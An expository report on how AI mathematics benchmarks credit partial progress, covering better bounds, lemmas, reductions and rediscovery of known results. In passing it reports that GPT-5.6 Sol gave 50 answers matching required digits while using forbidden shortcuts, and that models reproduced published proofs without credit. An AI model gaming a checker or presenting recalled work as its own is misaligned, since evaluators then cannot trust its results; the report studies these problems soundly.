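| After the first run | 529 | 1,570 | 1,041 | 11,859 |
| After the second run | 536 | 585 | 49 | 621 |

The starting upper bound came from rulers of length about 2n³. Opus 5 replaced them with a construction by Erdős and Turán whose length is about 2n², which accounts for most of the first drop. If points were given in proportion to the narrowing, the first run would get almost 98% of the credit at n = 28, mainly for beating a bound chosen to be weak. Fable 5.1 then used better constructions from the literature and a table of explicit rulers, including one with 28 marks and length 585.

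Distributed.net, a network of volunteers' computers, showed by exhaustive search that this ruler is the shortest possible, so f(28) = 585 exactly. The remaining gap of 49 comes entirely from the lower bound.

The search cannot close the gap, because finding no shorter ruler produces no object to check, and repeating the search in Lean would exceed SqueezeBench's budget. The gap therefore reflects what submitters have proved in Lean, which can be less than what mathematicians know. SqueezeBench's two records match only up to n = 5.

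### Fixed baselines in HorizonMath

HorizonMath also gives credit for better bounds, but compares each one with a published value that stays the same after a system beats it. The current version has 113 problems, according to *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026). Ten have known answers and are used for calibration. The rest require a better bound, an object nobody has found, or an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians can so far only compute numerically.

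The best of the nine systems tested, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved seven calibration problems and six unsolved ones. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three of the same six. Four of the six results are formulas. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it agrees with the known value to as many as 20 digits and a second AI model finds no forbidden shortcut, such as numerical integration or a hard-coded decimal. When run in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 50 answers that had the right digits but broke these rules.

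The other two results are better bounds. In one problem, the solver slides 128 thin triangles, each with a different slope, up and down so that they overlap and together cover as little area as possible. Uri Keich had found an arrangement with area 0.11921, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve reduced this to 0.11481. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 0.10915.

The second bound concerns the Ramsey number R(k,k), the smallest number of people that guarantees a group of k mutual acquaintances or k mutual strangers. It grows exponentially with k, but nobody knows the exact rate. The best published upper bound grows roughly like 3.7992^k. GPT-5.4 Pro lowered the base to 3.6961 by supplying better functions for a theorem that Gupta, Ndiaye, Norin and Wei published in 2024. HorizonMath's program checks that the functions meet the theorem's conditions, so the new bound depends on both the theorem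 and the program being correct. Wang and colleagues report that experts verified all six results.

The reported size of a gain depends on the baseline. In March, the project page *HorizonMath* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) gave the triangle improvement as 8.44%, measured against Keich. The current paper gives 4.93%, measured against AlphaEvolve. Both percentages imply an area of 0.10915, so they apparently refer to the same arrangement.

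Because the baselines are fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol also earned credit for beating 0.11481 and 3.7992 after GPT-5.4 Pro had already done so. Fixed baselines are reasonable for comparing models, since every model faces the same test. But after the first improvement, beating a baseline no longer shows that a model can advance the record, and once a winning answer is public, it may end up in later models' training data.

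### Archives of best constants

Public archives record the current bounds but are not tests. *Optimization Constants in Mathematics* (Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao, 2026) contains a table of the best known lower and upper bounds on constants from many areas of mathematics, and anyone can propose an update. The maintainers check that a claim is plausible but do not certify it, and they warn readers to consult the original source before relying on a bound. An asterisk marks bounds that have had very little verification.

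Whether a problem counts as solved can depend on how we treat a bound marked with an asterisk. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest area of a flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. The table gives a lower bound of 2.2195 and an upper bound of 2.37, but it also lists an upper bound of 2.2195 with an asterisk. If that bound is correct, the upper and lower bounds agree to every digit shown.

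The archive covers a far wider range of published mathematics than SqueezeBench, but its checks are weaker. SqueezeBench's record upper bound for R(5,5) is 58, which two kernels have verified, but the best published upper bound is 46.

The table also shows that a tiny gain can be important. The lower bound it lists for Landau's constant, a number from complex analysis, is 1/2 + 10^(−335). The extra term is far too small to affect any calculation, but it proves that the constant is greater than 1/2. A score based on the size of the improvement would give this result almost no credit.

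### Why Epoch AI stops at the first broken record

FrontierMath: Open Problems includes some tasks that ask for a new record. Epoch AI marks such a problem as solved once a solver breaks the original record, even though the underlying quantity is still unknown. It does this because it intends to include only records that people have tried hard to break. A new record has usually received much less attention, so the significance of breaking it again is harder to judge. Epoch AI plans to keep testing systems against the new records, but by default these records will not count as official entries. If the first success turns out to be a simple improvement that everyone had overlooked, Epoch AI says it will note this on the problem's page.

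SqueezeBench and Epoch AI each use a rule that makes sense for its starting point. SqueezeBench starts from weak bounds, so the first improvements mean the least, and later ones mean more as the records approach the published bounds. Epoch AI starts where many people have already failed, so the first improvement has the clearest meaning.

Epoch AI's reasoning also casts some doubt on the triangle result in HorizonMath. AlphaEvolve's record dated only from 2025, so few people had had much time to try to beat it. Wang and colleagues wanted problems that resist numerical optimisation, but GPT-5.4 Pro's answer is a program that optimises numerically. It starts from a few structured arrangements, shifts groups of triangles by small steps and keeps any change that reduces the area. Wang and colleagues see a geometric idea in how the program stacks triangles of similar slope. Even so, the result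 may mainly show that nobody had searched this problem very thoroughly.

### Gaps that shrink without closing

A method may produce a long series of better bounds and still be unable to reach the answer. The lower bounds for Golomb rulers, for example, come from counting distances, and a simple version of the argument shows how such a method reaches a limit.

Take a ruler with n marks and length L, and choose a whole number k. Call two marks r steps apart if r − 1 other marks lie between them, and consider all pairs at most k steps apart. There are

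N = (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + (n − k)

such pairs. Their distances are all different, so they add up to at least 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2.

The same total also has an upper limit. The pairs exactly r steps apart form r chains along the ruler, and the distances in one chain add up to at most L. Those pairs therefore contribute at most rL, and all the pairs together contribute at most (1 + 2 + … + k)L = k(k + 1)L/2. Comparing the two limits gives

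L ≥ N(N + 1) / (k(k + 1)).

For 28 marks, k = 1 gives the starting bound of 378. The bound improves to 477 for k = 2, 514 for k = 3 and 526 for k = 4, then falls to 525 for k = 5 and 518 for k = 6. No choice of k gives a bound above 526, so the early improvement does not continue towards 585.

For large n, the best k is close to √n, and the bound is then about n² − 2n^(3/2). Bernt Lindström published a bound of this form in 1969. Opus 5 reached the same form with more careful counting, which gave 529 at n = 28, and Opus 5.5 raised this to 536 by refining the smaller terms. The best published lower bound, from 2023, improves the second term but not the leading term, n², which is already right because there are rulers of about that length. More than fifty years of better lower bounds have not produced a formula for f(n).

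As in the hypergraph problem, a better bound at particular values of n may give no information about growth. The Roth number of n is the size of the largest set of whole numbers from 0 to n − 1 with no three evenly spaced members. SqueezeBench's record lower bound is exact for every n up to 209, but beyond that it grows only like n^0.638, more slowly than the best published bound. A record can combine a table of exact small values with a mediocre construction for larger n. The possibly new Ruzsa–Szemerédi bound has the same weakness. It beats published bounds at n = 50 and n = 100 but grows like n²/18, while mathematicians have proved that the true answer eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n².

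A better growth rate may likewise give no information about a particular n. GPT-5.4 Pro's Ramsey bound has the form 3.6961^(k + o(k)), where o(k) is an unspecified term that becomes negligible compared with k as k grows. For small k that term could be large, so the bound gives no numerical bound on R(5,5).

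## Credit for lemmas, reductions and conditional proofs

The theorem behind GPT-5.4 Pro's Ramsey bound is a reduction, because it turns the question into a search for suitable functions. A scheme that scores only bounds gives the theorem no credit beyond the bound it produces.

Suppose P is the conjecture a solver wants to prove. The table sets out what four kinds of intermediate result achieve.

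| Result | What the solver proves | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma | A statement L, meant for use in a proof of P | The other steps, including the argument from L to P |
| Reduction | If Q is true, then P is true | A proof of Q, which may be false even if P is true |
| Equivalent reformulation | P is true exactly when Q is true | A proof of Q, which may be no easier than P |
| Conditional proof | If H is true, then P is true, where H is a known unproved claim | A proof of H |

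Reductions and conditional proofs have the same logical form and differ mostly in what people do next. Mathematicians try to prove the statement to which they have reduced a problem, but they often wait for someone else to prove the hypothesis behind a conditional proof. Number theorists have proved many theorems assuming the Riemann hypothesis. If the Lean proof of that hypothesis from November 2026 holds up, the theorems that rely on no other unproved assumption are now unconditional, with no change to their proofs.

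The direction of a reduction also matters. A proof that the Collatz conjecture implies P would offer a route to proving P. Adamczewski and Bloom would have liked to credit the converse kind of proof, that P implies Collatz, which only gives a reason to expect P to be very hard.

### A proof plan as a tree

A solver can draw a plan for a proof as a tree, with the conjecture at the top and the statements that would prove it below. Some goals need all of their subgoals, while others need only one because the subgoals are alternative routes. Here is an invented plan for Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

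- **Goldbach's conjecture** (needs both parts)
  - Lemma 1: every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes.
  - **Every even number above 1,000 is the sum of two primes** (needs either route)
    - **Factor route** (needs all four lemmas)
      - Lemma 2: an even number minus an odd prime is odd.
      - Lemma 3: an odd number above 1 that is not prime has an odd prime factor no larger than its square root.
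      - Lemma 4: twice a prime is the sum of two primes.
      - Lemma 5: for every even n above 1,000 that is not twice a prime, there is an odd prime p below n − 1 such that n − p has no odd prime factor up to its own square root.
    - **Counting route:** a formula for the number of ways to write n as the sum of two primes, accurate enough to show that this number is never zero.

The factor route is logically sound. Lemma 5 gives a prime p, Lemma 2 shows that n − p is odd, and Lemma 3 then shows that n − p is prime. Lemma 4 covers the numbers that Lemma 5 leaves out.

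A computer can check Lemma 1 in a moment, and Lemmas 2, 3 and 4 can each be proved in a line or two. A solver who proves all four has 80% of the lemmas on this route, but has only checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 1,000, because Lemma 5 restates the conjecture for the remaining numbers. If n is the sum of two odd primes p and q, then n − p equals q, which has no smaller prime factor.

Scoring the tree according to which subgoals each goal needs avoids the inflated figure. Each lemma scores 1 if someone has proved it and 0 otherwise. A goal that needs all its subgoals gets the lowest of their scores, and a goal that needs any one of them gets the highest. The factor route and the counting route then both score 0, and so does the conjecture. But this is all-or-nothing scoring again, because a plan with only one routine step left would also score 0.

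The value of the four lemmas depends on how hard they were and how hard the fifth is. Suppose a solver had an independent 50% chance of proving each lemma in some other five-lemma plan. The chance of completing that plan would start at 0.5^5, or about 3%, and rise to 50% once four lemmas were proved. In the Goldbach plan, the four easy lemmas were nearly certain from the start, so proving them hardly changes the chance of success. Counting proved lemmas gives 80% credit in both cases. The difficulty of a missing lemma is hard to estimate in advance, and evaluators in *OpenProblemBench* (2026) list "an unproved necessary lemma" among the reasons some attempts remained partial.

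### How PACE fixes the question in advance

A scheme can also judge each result against the original question instead of counting lemmas. *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for six open problems in optimisation, the study of how to find the minimum of a function efficiently. PACE is an AI agent that revises its conjectures while it tries to prove them, so it could easily end up proving something other than what the task required.

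For each problem, the task sets out in advance the assumptions, the conclusions sought and any alternative endpoints that would also count as an answer. A conditional theorem can earn full marks only if the task allows that endpoint. Other correct results earn partial credit for what they contribute to the original objective. Reviewers give a single whole number, without adding up points for separate lemmas:

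- **0:** no confirmed result that addresses the task
- **1–2:** limited correct observations
- **3–4:** a substantial partial result, with an essential part of the argument missing
- **5–6:** the core result, with small gaps that look repairable
- **7:** a complete proof of an endpoint that the task allows

On this scale, the four easy Goldbach lemmas would probably earn 1 or 2 points out of 7.

Miao and colleagues compared three ways of using GPT-5.6 Sol: a single answer, a fifth draft after four rounds of criticism and revision, and PACE. GPT-6 Astra and human reviewers scored the results separately. The table lists Astra's score first, then the human score.

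| Case | Question | Single answer | Fifth draft | PACE | What PACE left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | How many steps does it take to minimise a function whose curvature can grow with its slope? | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 7 / 6 | A gap in the written argument |
| C2 | Is a known method for networked machines with noisy data the best possible? | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 5 / 5 | Confirming how the original bound counts samples |
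| C3 | Can networked machines work at a speed set by their combined function, not their individual ones? | 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 4 / 5 | The requested dependence on the network's connectivity |
| C4 | Can machines with changing one-way links manage with one update per round of messages? | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 6 / 6 | Details of the start-up and the output |
| C5 | Is an extra factor of ln n necessary for n machines? | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 4 | The question of the extra factor |
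| C6 | How slowly can the standard algorithm BFGS converge, and does any run converge that slowly? | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 7 / 7 | Nothing |

PACE had the highest score on every problem, and the model and human scores never differed by more than one point. The comparison with single answers is not very informative because each used at most about 1.1 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), while PACE used 5.5 to 18.5 million. The fifth drafts used nearly as many tokens as PACE, except on C1. GPT-5.6 Sol also drafted the marking schemes, though without seeing any of the answers.

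C6 was the only problem on which both reviews gave full marks. Part of the answer was already known. Yuan had shown in 1984, for a broader family of algorithms and less smooth functions, that the order of convergence can be arbitrarily close to the slowest possible. PACE constructed a single run, on a smooth function, that converges at exactly the slowest possible order.

The result on C1 is conditional. The task proposed a formula for the number of steps, and PACE's bound is larger by a factor of about

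e^((1 + L₁R)/2),

where R bounds the distance from the starting point to the minimum and L₁ describes how fast the curvature can grow with the slope. When L₁R is 1, the factor is about 2.7. When L₁R is 20, it is about 36,000. PACE therefore reaches the proposed formula only if L₁R stays below a fixed limit. The task allowed extra conditions of this kind, so the model reviewer could give 7, and the human reviewers took off a point only for the gap in the written argument. The unrestricted version is still unresolved.

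PACE's work on C1 also shows how a lemma can remain true but lose its relevance. PACE had proved a limit on the curvature within a certain distance of the minimum, but then revised its conjecture. The lemma was still correct, but it would help only if the algorithm's path stayed within that distance, which PACE had to prove again for the revised conjecture. When Miao and colleagues turned off the component that triggers these checks, the scores on C1 fell from 7 and 6 to 3 and 2. They scored only one submission for each version, so chance may explain some of the drop. Still, a scheme that credits a lemma for its place in a plan should reconsider that credit when the plan changes.

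### Adding up points in a known proof

The same benchmark, ResearchProofBench, includes 51 tasks with published proofs, and for these Miao and colleagues do award points for parts of a proof. They divide each proof into 6 to 17 checkpoints worth 100 points in total, and each checkpoint into three claims graded from 0 to 4. A claim that depends on another claim graded below 3 can get at most 2, so a conclusion drawn from an unproved lemma earns at most half marks.

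This cap applies only to claims that depend on the missing step. In the Goldbach plan, the four easy lemmas do not depend on Lemma 5, so they would keep all their points.

Similar totals can also reflect very different progress. With four equally weighted checkpoints, a solver gets 50 points for completing two and skipping the others, or for getting halfway through all four. PACE scored 51 on one task without completing any checkpoint, and 52 on another where it completed checkpoints worth 44 points.

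Systems with higher average scores did not always complete more proofs. QED, another AI agent, averaged 62.2 points and completed 9 of the 51 proofs, while GPT-5.6 Sol with a simple instruction to check its own work averaged 60.9 points and completed 14. PACE led on both measures, with 75.2 points and 20 complete proofs.

### Variants and solved neighbours in Formal Conjectures

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a public collection, hosted by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean. Of these, 1,642 are open and 2,923 have known solutions, many of which have not been formalized. The other 2,994 are supporting statements, such as textbook facts and tests of definitions.

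Contributors often state variants of a conjecture beside it. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size 4k. The general conjecture can appear alongside the solved cases, up to k = 166, and the first open case, k = 167. Each statement has its own label, and a solver either proves it or does not. The collection has no scale for grading helpful but incomplete arguments. A simple count of solved statements also ignores their importance, since a proof for k = 167 would settle one open statement and a proof for every k would settle only two.

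The related solved problems help catch mistakes in the Lean code. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd, including those beyond the polynomial's highest power. Lean treats these as zero, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Trying to prove that 1 + x has odd coefficients would have exposed the error. Contributors have fixed 291 mistranslations of various kinds.

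It also helps that people write these statements before anyone has a solution to fit them to. For its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI used the collection's existing Lean version of statements C and D, with only technical changes.

Lean's kernel can certify the proof of a lemma just as it can certify a full solution. It can also certify a reduction, such as a proof that a particular lemma implies Goldbach's conjecture for numbers above 1,000. But it cannot certify that the lemma is any easier to prove than the conjecture, so it would accept even a trivial reduction, such as a proof that Goldbach's conjecture implies itself.

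The same limit affects problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. *Formal Conjectures* notes that Lean cannot check whether an answer is mathematically meaningful. A solver asked which numbers have a certain property could reply "the set of numbers with that property" and prove it immediately. Someone with mathematical judgement has to reject that answer, just as they have to reject a lemma that does not help solve the problem.

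### The sensitivity conjecture and the hypercube

Some reductions do lead to a solution. The sensitivity conjecture concerns Boolean functions, which take a string of bits (zeros and ones) and return a single bit. The sensitivity s(f) of a function f is the largest number of bits in any input that would each change the output if flipped alone. The block sensitivity bs(f) is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits in any input that would each change the output if all the bits in the group were flipped together. A group can be a single bit, so bs(f) is at least s(f). Nisan and Szegedy conjectured that there is a constant C such that bs(f) ≤ s(f)^C for every f.

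In 1992 Gotsman and Linial translated a closely related question into geometry. The n-dimensional hypercube has one corner for each string of n bits, and two corners are neighbours if their strings differ in one bit. The strings with an even number of ones make up exactly half the corners, and no two of them are neighbours. Suppose someone divides the corners into two groups of unequal size. Must some corner have many neighbours in its own group? Gotsman and Linial proved that the following two statements are equivalent for any increasing function h:

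- However someone divides the corners into two unequal groups, some corner has at least h(n) neighbours in its own group.
- Every Boolean function satisfies s(f) ≥ h(deg f), where deg f is the degree of the polynomial that represents f.

Chung, Füredi, Graham and Seymour had proved in 1988 that the number of neighbours is at least about ½ log₂ n, and had found an example with only about √n. For n = 1,000,000, these values are about 10 and 1,000. Their lower bound was too weak to prove the sensitivity conjecture, because a logarithmic h bounds the degree only by an exponential function of s(f).

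Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, raised the lower bound to √n. His proof is short:

1. Write a matrix with a row and a column for each corner. Put 1 or −1 where two corners are neighbours and 0 elsewhere, choosing the signs so that the square of the matrix is n times the identity.
2. The eigenvalues of this matrix, the factors by which it stretches certain vectors, are then √n and −√n, and each occurs 2^(n−1) times.
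3. Take any 2^(n−1) + 1 corners and delete the rows and columns of all the others. By a theorem of Cauchy, the smaller matrix still has an eigenvalue of at least √n.
4. No eigenvalue of the smaller matrix can exceed the largest number of non-zero entries in a row. That number is the most neighbours any chosen corner has among the chosen corners, so it is at least √n.

By Gotsman and Linial's theorem, s(f) is therefore at least the square root of deg f. Tal had already proved that bs(f) ≤ (deg f)², so

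bs(f) ≤ (deg f)² ≤ s(f)⁴,

which proves the conjecture with C = 4. Huang's own theorem does not mention Boolean functions. The reduction and the older bound on block sensitivity connect it to the conjecture.

In 1992 nobody could know that the hypercube statement would lead to a proof. *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov, 2010) collects many statements equivalent to the conjecture, involving matrix rank, decision trees and other measures of a function, but describes progress on the conjecture itself as limited. It proves one further equivalence, but only by assuming a separate conjecture. *A Note on a Communication Game* (Drucker, 2017) shows that a strong enough lower bound for a certain communication game would imply the hypercube statement, but Huang's proof does not use the game. A scheme with a fixed reward for each reformulation would have paid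 for all of these results.

### Credit when proved or credit when used

A scheme can credit a lemma as soon as someone proves it, or only once it forms part of a full solution. Gotsman and Linial would earn credit in 1992 under the first rule and 27 years later under the second.

Early credit is the only practical choice for comparing AI systems, since their makers replace them within months. It also keeps a solver's score from depending on whether someone else completes the solution. But it encourages solvers to prove easy lemmas, especially if they can choose the lemmas themselves. Someone else can list the lemmas before the test, as Miao and colleagues do for published proofs. For an open problem, though, whoever writes the list has to guess which lemmas a solution will need.

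Waiting for a full solution removes the guesswork about which partial results deserve credit. The reduction of Fermat's Last Theorem to a claim about elliptic curves would qualify, because mathematicians later proved enough of that claim to complete the proof. One statement in *Formal Conjectures* moved from open to solved simply because it followed from a related conjecture that someone had just settled. When the full proof is in Lean, software can trace which lemmas it relies on.

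Even then, whether the final proof uses a lemma is a poor measure of the lemma's importance. If someone proved Lemma 5, the finished proof of Goldbach's conjecture would also use the trivial fact that an even number minus an odd prime is odd. A good lemma on a route that nobody completes would get no credit, and a lemma might lose its credit if someone found a shorter proof without it. Above all, this credit could be given only once the problem was solved, so it couldn't provide advance warning of a solution.

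For early warning, a scheme could record each lemma with the date of its proof and later note whether a solution used it. Over many problems, including those that remain unsolved, the record would show which kinds of lemma tend to be used in solutions. PACE's reviewers already make a similar judgement when they score a result by its contribution to the original objective. Miao and colleagues do not test whether a result with 5 points is more likely to lead to a solution than one with 2.

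## Credit for reproducing known partial results

Before asking a system to make new progress on an open problem, evaluators can ask it to prove partial results that mathematicians have already proved. They then don't have to guess which lemmas will matter. For example, Problem 126 in Bloom's catalogue concerns how few primes can divide the pairwise sums of a set of n numbers. Before Astra settled it in 2026, an evaluator could have asked each system to prove the bound that Erdős and Turán published in 1934. Because that bound has a known proof, a system couldn't have failed because the target was false or unprovable.

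Reproducing a known result may show that the system understood the task, that it has the background and methods the problem needs, or that the verifier accepts correct answers. The evaluator can test the verifier without an AI system by submitting the known answer. Even a copied answer is fairly good evidence that the system understood the task, because the system had to recognise the right result and submit it in the right form. Only a system that worked out the result itself has shown that it has the methods. Epoch AI's warm-ups test whether the system understands the task and whether the verifier works. The SqueezeBench agents that caught up with published bounds could search the web, so their gains are weak evidence that they could have found those bounds themselves.

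### Remembered, looked up or derived

A system can recall a known result from its training data, look it up or derive it. It is often hard to tell which it did, even from the full conversation.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes a case from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked OpenAI's GPT-5 about error-correcting codes. In terms of graphs, their question is how few graphs on the same n points are enough for every group of two or more points to contain an odd number of edges in at least one graph. For three points, one triangle is enough, since each pair contains one edge and the whole set contains three.

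After several false arguments, GPT-5 proved that at least ⌊n/2⌋ graphs are necessary, using a classical result called the Chevalley–Warning theorem. For even n, an argument of this kind runs as follows:

1. Describe a group of points by n variables, each equal to 1 if the point is in the group and 0 if not. The number of edges that a graph has inside the group is then a polynomial of degree 2.
2. Look for a group with an even number of points and an even number of edges in each of r graphs. This gives r equations of degree 2 and one of degree 1, all modulo 2, so the degrees add up to 2r + 1.
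3. By the theorem, the number of solutions is even whenever the degrees add up to less than n. This is the case if r is below n/2.
4. The empty group is one solution, so there must be another. It has at least two points and an even number of edges in every graph, so r graphs are not enough.

Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction that matched the bound. They soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* concludes that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without naming its source. The false starts, and other attempts that produced only weaker bounds, leave some doubt about this, and a system might also arrive at the same short proof independently. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro whether it knew of the question, it named Alon's paper.

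### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

Looking up an answer can also be mistaken for discovering one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, because GPT-5 had found published papers that he did not know about. The post was soon gone, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

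In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe giving GPT-5 each problem that Bloom's site listed as open and telling it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress. GPT-5 found full solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others. Some were hard to find. The solution to problem 1043, for example, was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

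One of the partial results combined searching with reasoning. Problem 750 asks for a graph that needs infinitely many colours, but in which any m vertices include almost m/2 with no edges between them. GPT-5 found a 1982 theorem about a slightly different property, in which almost all of any m vertices can be split into two sets with no edges inside either set. It then added the step that the larger set has almost m/2 vertices. This answer is hard to classify using only the labels "looked up" and "derived", though the hard part clearly came from the 1982 paper.

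The mistaken claim depended on what "open" means. According to Sawhney and Sellke, the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has looked for a published solution and not found one. A system can therefore reproduce a known result on a problem that everyone involved believes to be open.

This happened again in December 2025, when Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 problems that the site listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts were able to grade 200 candidate solutions. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 50 were valid but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Of the remaining 13, five were published solutions that Aletheia had found, three were solutions it had produced that people later found in the literature, and five appeared to be new,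 though three of those covered only part of a problem. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts searched further. Searching the literature and working out what each problem was meant to ask took longer than checking the proofs.

One of the three reproduced solutions was a counterexample to problem 397. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, found the same counterexample independently. The problem later turned out to be nearly identical to one set in 2012 to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues use the phrase "subconscious plagiarism" for the risk that a model will reproduce something from its training data without credit.

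### How OpenFrontiers tests rediscovery

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark of 200 mathematical problems stated in Lean. People or AI systems solved 110 of them in 2026, and these test whether a system can rediscover a solution. The other 90 are still open and test whether it can find a new one. A solved problem qualifies only if it was publicly posed before it was solved, nobody has located an earlier answer, and the solution settles the question exactly as posed, so solving a special case does not count. The benchmark therefore requires full solutions, which are usually harder to produce than the partial results that came before them. Some of the questions are themselves parts of larger problems, such as the Navier–Stokes statements that allow an outside force.

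For each solved problem, the benchmark records the earliest public solution that Yao and colleagues could locate, whether a preprint, a dated post or a code release. Later publication or formalisation does not change the date. They also grade the evidence that the problem has been solved:

- **Tier A (85 problems):** they compiled a complete Lean proof, or recomputed an exact finite object such as a counterexample.
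- **Tier B (21):** a publication, an independent proof or the source list supports a complete solution, but they did not verify it themselves.
- **Tier C (4):** someone has claimed a solution that still needs verification.

For 50 of the 110 problems, Yao and colleagues also used a known solution to prove the benchmark's formal statement. These proofs show directly that each of the 50 has a correct answer that the verifier can accept, even if no AI system finds one.

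A solver gets a Lean file with a neutral label, Python with mathematical libraries, and three hours. The file contains no answer and no live link that would reveal the problem's status. Yao and colleagues also edited 47 files to rewrite comments that hinted at the answer. On a yes-or-no question, the solver must choose an answer and prove it, and two independent checkers must accept the proof.

Yao and colleagues tested seven models on 40 solved and 10 open problems under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, a model cannot consult outside sources. With frozen retrieval, it can search several sites for material that was public before 6 January 2026. With live web access, it can also find the published solutions.

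The table gives the results on the 40 solved problems when the software prompted agents to continue if they stopped early. The "clean" column leaves out any problem whose solution came from the same company's models or appeared on or before the model's training cutoff.

| Model | Closed-book | Closed-book, clean problems only | Frozen retrieval | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 4 of 15 | 5 | 27 |
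| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 of 30 | 3 | 24 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 3 of 33 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 of 5 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 2 of 15 | 0 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 of 19 | 0 | 2 |

The live-web scores mostly measure the ability to find and adapt a published proof. Across all runs, including those where agents could stop at any time, models solved 181 problems with live web access, and in 167 of these they had fetched a known source of the solution. In a typical case, Problem 152 in Bloom's catalogue, models failed in all 28 attempts without the live web but succeeded in 11 of 14 with it, each time after opening a page that links to the published proof.

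Without live web access, models succeeded in only 53 of 1,120 attempts. Three problems with short human solutions account for 44 of these successes. Almost every score on the harder problems is zero, so the benchmark barely distinguishes between the models on them.

A failure is also hard to interpret. When agents could stop at will, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically gave up within 20 seconds in the closed-book condition and solved nothing. It solved four problems when the software repeatedly prompted it to continue. Some targets, including the unit distance conjecture and the forced Navier–Stokes problem, are also very large for a three-hour test, so a model could know the idea behind either solution and still score zero. For the Navier–Stokes problem, the Lean proof alone took GPT-6 Astra far longer than three hours.

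### Training cutoffs, closed books and comparing proofs

A model can't remember a solution published after its training cutoff. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI reports that as of 29 October 2026 the latest published cutoff of any model it had evaluated was June, before the first solution to any of the 68 problems. But a cutoff doesn't rule out recall if an older solution exists under another name, as it did for problem 397. This check also relies on the cutoff date the model's maker published.

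Cutoffs are more useful with recently solved problems, but these run out quickly. Yao and colleagues use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's release date as its cutoff because its maker published none. The model came out in September, which left only five clean problems for it. AI systems also supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solved problems, and a later model from the same company as one of those systems may have learned from that system's work even if the model's official cutoff predates it.

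Leaving out suspect problems can change the difficulty of the test. GPT-6.1-sol solved 4 of its 15 clean problems but only 3 of the other 25, the opposite of what we would expect if it relied mainly on memory. But this doesn't rule out memory, because the three problems with short human solutions all remain in the clean set, while many of the removed problems are famous conjectures that OpenAI's models solved.

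Cutting off web access prevents a system from looking up the answer during the test, but not from reproducing one it learned in training. It may also block access to background papers that a mathematician would normally consult. Frozen retrieval restores access to some of these papers, though it did not consistently raise scores in OpenFrontiers. Search engines index the current text of a page, so Yao and colleagues had to check each search result against the version that existed before the cutoff.

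Another remedy is to compare the system's proof with the published one. Feng and colleagues scanned Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure it had not taken the three reproduced solutions directly from the literature. They acknowledge that it could still have absorbed them during training or through other sources. A different proof is better evidence than an identical one that the system derived the result itself, but the method may still be borrowed. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 728 that appeared to settle an open question, but one of Feng's co-authors, who helped produce it, says that the argument closely follows earlier human work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods.

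Software can help with the comparison. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe PriorProof, which tests whether a proof's techniques occur in a dated collection of formal proofs. But they warn that a technique can be missing from the collection without being new. Lean cannot show that a proof is new either, since it accepts copied proofs as well as original ones.

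### Matches and misses in Tao's wiki

Terence Tao set up a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Besides proofs, it records constructions of mathematical objects that fell short of the best earlier one, matched it or slightly improved on it. It can therefore show that a system got within 1% of a known bound, which a list of solved problems would leave out.

A system that matches the best known result has reproduced a partial result, but it may have remembered the construction. A slight improvement can't be an exact copy of the old record, though the system may have reached it by adjusting the published construction. Researchers who tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found that it did not match earlier results on every problem, and they thought more traditional methods could probably have achieved some of its improvements.

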